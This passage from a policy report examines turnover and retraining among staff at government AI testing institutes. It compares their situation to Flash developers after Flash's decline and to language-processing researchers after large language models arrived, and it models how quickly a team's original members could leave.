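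The Flash specialists were no more likely than the comparison group to leave the site, but some of them got less work after the change. People with any Flash experience worked roughly 10% fewer hours than similar freelancers, and the estimate for somebody who had worked only on Flash was about 20%. The third of developers who had been out of school longest lost pay and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, gained.

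According to *The Death of a Technical Skill*, how well Flash developers adjusted depended heavily on their other skills. Younger developers with another skill to fall back on adjusted especially quickly. Developers who already knew HTML5, the main successor to Flash, got more hours of work. Those who knew a general programming language such as Java earned more per hour than other former Flash developers. But those whose other skills were mostly in Adobe products lost hours.

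Horton and Tambe also estimated that Flash experience raised a developer's pay on other projects by about two-thirds as much as experience of those other projects did. Few other studies have tried to measure how much of a specialism carries over. The figure for AI testing could be very different, but the result shows that people can gain useful general skills while working on a technology that is dying out.

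In 2017 the researchers surveyed 186 former Flash developers who were still on the site. The developers said they learned new skills mainly from paid projects and online forums, and least from classes. They typically bid about 40% below the market rate to win their first projects in a new skill, so they paid for much of their retraining themselves.

### Why a government institute is different

A civil servant's salary doesn't fall by 40% during retraining. That makes it easier for the employee, but the employer has to pay for the retraining and do without some of the person's usual work. Freelancers can also choose a new skill without asking anyone, whereas a tester at AISI who wanted to learn protein design would need a manager to agree that it was worth the time.

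The Flash developers also had plenty of warning and could see what would replace Flash. About a fifth of Flash projects already mentioned HTML5 when Jobs made his announcement. Government testers, however, may have to wait until a company releases a powerful new system before they know what to learn.

The biggest difference is that the market worked well because developers abandoned Flash quickly, whereas quick departures could be a serious problem for an institute. Younger developers began to charge more for Flash projects than for other work, apparently because Flash experience would no longer help their careers. If AI specialists came to believe that language models would soon be replaced, AISI might have to pay extra to keep staff who would test the models, even while a billion people still used them. Horton and Tambe suggest that employers offer work on ageing technologies to older staff,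 who have less reason to worry about what a skill will be worth in 20 years.

### The language researchers

Researchers in natural-language processing are a closer comparison, because they were already working on AI and some now test it for a living. For decades they built separate programs for separate tasks, such as translating a sentence or deciding whether a review was favourable. GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in 2022, could do many of these tasks from a written instruction.

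In 2025 Quanta Magazine published interviews with 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had tried GPT-3 on the topics of recent students' dissertations, and thought it would take a month to reproduce work that had taken a student five years. R. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that ChatGPT had eliminated entire types of research.

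Most of the people they described stayed. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, said that students further into their dissertations had to change direction sharply. Dugan didn't know anyone who quit, though some lost enthusiasm and did less. Researchers at companies could have less choice. At the AI company Hugging Face, a manager told Nazneen Rajani that the company had dismissed some of the research team and that everyone else would now have to train large models.

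Some moved into work much like that of the government institutes. Sam Bowman, who as an academic checked the scores that other researchers submitted to a benchmark, now works at Anthropic. Julian Michael was a doctoral student when Google's language model BERT upended the field in 2018, and later headed a safety and evaluations laboratory at Scale AI.

Many older researchers had been through such a change before. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 26 researchers around the time ChatGPT came out. The interviewees described a new dominant method every few years, and larger upheavals when statistical methods replaced hand-written rules and neural networks later replaced many of those methods. One interviewee knew linguists who had left because they felt alienated by the emphasis on machine learning.

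Neither set of interviews can show how many people left. Gururaja and colleagues spoke only to people with at least three relevant publications, and acknowledge that these are people who succeeded and persisted. The field was also growing fast, which makes it easier to change direction without changing career. The number of people publishing in its main conferences and journals rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022. Governments would still need AI testers after a change of technology, but they might not need more of them.

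### Which of their skills survived

The skills that disappeared were mostly ways of making a particular kind of program work, such as writing grammatical rules by hand or deciding which features of a sentence the program should consider. Christopher Potts of Stanford told Quanta that classifying the emotion in a sentence, once a central problem, had become peripheral. One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed grouped prompt engineering with the older work of choosing features, and dismissed both as "just poking at the model". If that is right, government staff who are mainly good at prompting are the most at risk of having their skills become obsolete.

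Knowing how to evaluate a system and collect good data stayed useful for much longer. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) looks back to 2005, when translation researchers began to use very large n-gram models, which predict the next word from how often it has followed the previous few. The paper argues that several lessons from that time still apply, including that data limits many applications more than hardware does and that nobody has fully solved realistic evaluation. It also argues that large laboratories' advantage in scale is temporary and that there is still room for speculative ideas.

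The tests themselves have become obsolete faster and faster. Gururaja and colleagues heard that researchers spent about 20 years improving programs that label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, whereas programs "solved" many recent benchmarks within a few years or even months. So researchers still needed to know how to build a good test, but they couldn't rely on any one test for long.

Skill in experimental design also remained useful, and sometimes showed experts that their own intuitions were wrong. Based on years of experience with earlier systems, Potts expected GPT-3 to fail a set of logic questions and planned to show colleagues that it was only a "party trick". After several attempts, Potts had to tell them it was much more than that. McCoy remembers a similar mistake in 2017, when a research team decided that transformers were a passing fad.

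Julie Kallini, who began a doctorate in 2023, responded to the upheaval by focusing on the fundamentals of machine learning, because it seemed unwise to specialise only in trends that might not last. An AI office could advise new recruits to do the same.

### How long do government staff stay?

The best public evidence on AISI's contracts is the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* for April to September 2025. It lists 15 appointments at AISI, six of them dated October 2025, and all are for 24 months. Seven are for engineers or engineering managers, and the others include the heads of testing and alignment.

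The minimum salary for these posts' pay band was due to rise to £105,000 in 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications* (2026). The list leaves out anyone below that level, whose contracts may differ.

The AI Office's terms are more flexible. Its contract staff start on one-year contracts, which the European Commission can extend to six years in total. A biology post at CAISI can be extended to four years.

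Contract lengths don't show how long people stay, because some leave early and others get extensions. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) includes 12-month extensions for an adviser on AI and robotics and for the Ministry of Defence's chief data and AI officer, but none for AISI. None of the three AI offices appears to publish figures on departures or renewals.

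The remaining evidence is individual cases. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create AISI, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced a move back to California for family reasons after about two years in post. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) describes the role as a favourite job and says Irving will continue to advise the institute. People who stay don't usually announce it, so these cases may make turnover look higher than it is.

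Higher pay at AI companies gives people a reason to leave. AISI's staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Some call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests that they didn't plan to stay for their whole career. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, but that is worth most to people who stay for decades. Transformer reports that the AI Office's advertised salaries in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax.

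Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI who now works for a non-profit, described two obstacles besides money in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He said that rigid promotion rules can frustrate specialists, and that security clearance can keep out experts who haven't lived in Britain for long, so they can't share what they know in classified discussions.

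### How quickly a team could disappear

Suppose the same proportion of a team leaves every month and the average stay is s years. The share of today's team still there after t years is then

share remaining = e^(−t/s)

With an average stay of two years, the share after three years is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. The answer changes a great deal with other assumptions:

| Assumption | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
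|---|---|---|---|
| Steady departures, average stay of two years | 61% | 37% | 22% |
| Steady departures, average stay of four years | 78% | 61% | 47% |
| Everyone starts today and leaves after exactly two years | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| As above, but half the team stays for another two years | 100% | 50% | 50% |

AISI could move from the third row to the fourth by renewing half its contracts. The renewal rate therefore matters more than the length of the first contract, but outsiders can't see it. Growth would also reduce the original members' share of the team. If a team of 100 doubled over three years and 22 of its original members stayed, they would make up 11% of the larger team.

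Short contracts also discourage retraining. If everyone stayed exactly two years and start dates were evenly spread, the average person would have one year left. Someone who spent that year learning protein design would finish as the contract ran out, and the next employer would get most of the benefit. At the AI Office, staff who stayed the full six years would have three years left on average, so a year of study would make much more sense.

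### Is turnover good or bad for an institute?

Turnover would help AISI hire for a new technology. If staff left at a steady rate and stayed two years on average, about 39 people in a team of 100 would leave within a year. AISI could then hire people who knew the new technology without dismissing anybody. If staff stayed four years on average, only about 22 would leave in that time.

But the people who left would take their general skills with them, including those that matter most after a change. A newly hired protein modeller might know what a system could do, but not how to explain an uncertain result to a minister or which company executive to call about a dangerous flaw. Irving's technical advice at AISI shows how such breadth can develop. About 80% of it at first concerned safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, but later about 80% ranged across most of the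 institute's research teams.

In the Flash study, people with good alternatives moved fastest. An institute that waited too long to start work on the new technology might therefore lose its most adaptable staff and keep the ones who knew only language models. It could reduce this risk by letting the adaptable staff work on the new technology before another employer offered them the chance.

New recruits wouldn't necessarily bring different skills, either. AISI hires its technical staff from leading industry, academic and non-profit labs, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such recruits bring recent knowledge of how companies train their models, which is useful as long as those companies build the most capable AI. But if AISI kept hiring from the same places, it could replace its whole team and still have mostly language-model specialists.

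The AI Office might find protein-design experts easier to afford, since many of them work in universities. Transformer describes the office's salaries as decent by academic standards, though far below what AI companies pay. CAISI's severe shortage of candidates for its biological-model post suggests that salary wouldn't be the only difficulty in hiring them.

Whether turnover would do more good than harm depends on how AI changed. If systems had no text channel, the institute would badly need new specialists, and vacancies would make room for them. If systems had new internals, it would need experienced people who could tell when a system that looked familiar was behaving differently from earlier ones. If systems kept learning after release, long service would also be useful, because someone who had tested a system for three years would be more likely to notice a gradual change in it.

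Some people who leave keep working on the same problems for another government. Transformer reported in 2025 that at least two AI Office staff had moved to AISI that year. Staff can also pass on what they know before they go. Wallich and a colleague at AISI developed training that has reached more than 400 civil servants, many of whom will probably be in government long after the current testers leave. The training covers only the basics, so it prepares officials to understand the testers' advice but not to replace them.

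### What an institution can remember

The offices have several ways to preserve knowledge when people leave. AISI has its testing software, logs and Engineering Playbook. The AI Office has been recruiting operations staff with experience in knowledge management, and paralegals to keep its procedure manuals up to date. Such records can last a long time, as the American nuclear regulator found when it turned to Oak Ridge for help with molten salt reactors.

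Shared software also helps newcomers start quickly. Gururaja and colleagues heard that common tools had cut the time new students in language processing needed to get started from about six months to a few weeks. AISI's tools probably do the same for new testers of language models, but they would save less time with a new kind of AI, because somebody would first have to work out what to test.

However, software can outlast people's understanding of it. One researcher described a widely shared piece of evaluation code that assumed a certain data format but didn't document this. Other researchers used it with data in a different format and got "massively inflated" scores on a well-known dataset. The person who wrote the code might have spotted the problem at once. A government office could easily make the same mistake if it adapted old tests to a new system after their designers had left. To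 guard against this, staff would need to record their choices and the reasons for them, including which methods they tried and abandoned.

AISI's hiring powers could be as useful as its records. British civil servants are normally hired through open competition, but the law allows exceptions. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes a scheme called class approvals, which the Commission piloted with AISI after an approach in 2024. The scheme lets AISI appoint people to agreed types of role without asking the Commission about each one. In return, AISI must hold technical and behavioural interviews and report whom it hires. The Commission notes that top AI specialists are used to starting a job within about a week of applying.

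The AI Office takes several months to hire someone, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It can hire only EU citizens, whereas AISI can consider nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. AISI is therefore much better placed to hire specialists if a new kind of AI appears suddenly. The job titles on the Commission's list, such as "research engineer", don't mention language models, so AISI could probably use the same powers to hire people who have never worked on one.

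The hiring powers aren't guaranteed to last. The Commission granted them to DSIT because the work was urgent and nobody else in government had the skills, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has since become part of the Cabinet Office. The powers let AISI hire specialists quickly but only for a fixed period, which is one reason its contracts are short. AISI could keep using them to hire experts in new technologies and create a few permanent jobs for people whose skills would carry over to those technologies. It would normally have to open the permanent jobs to everyone, but its own staff would have a good chance of getting them.
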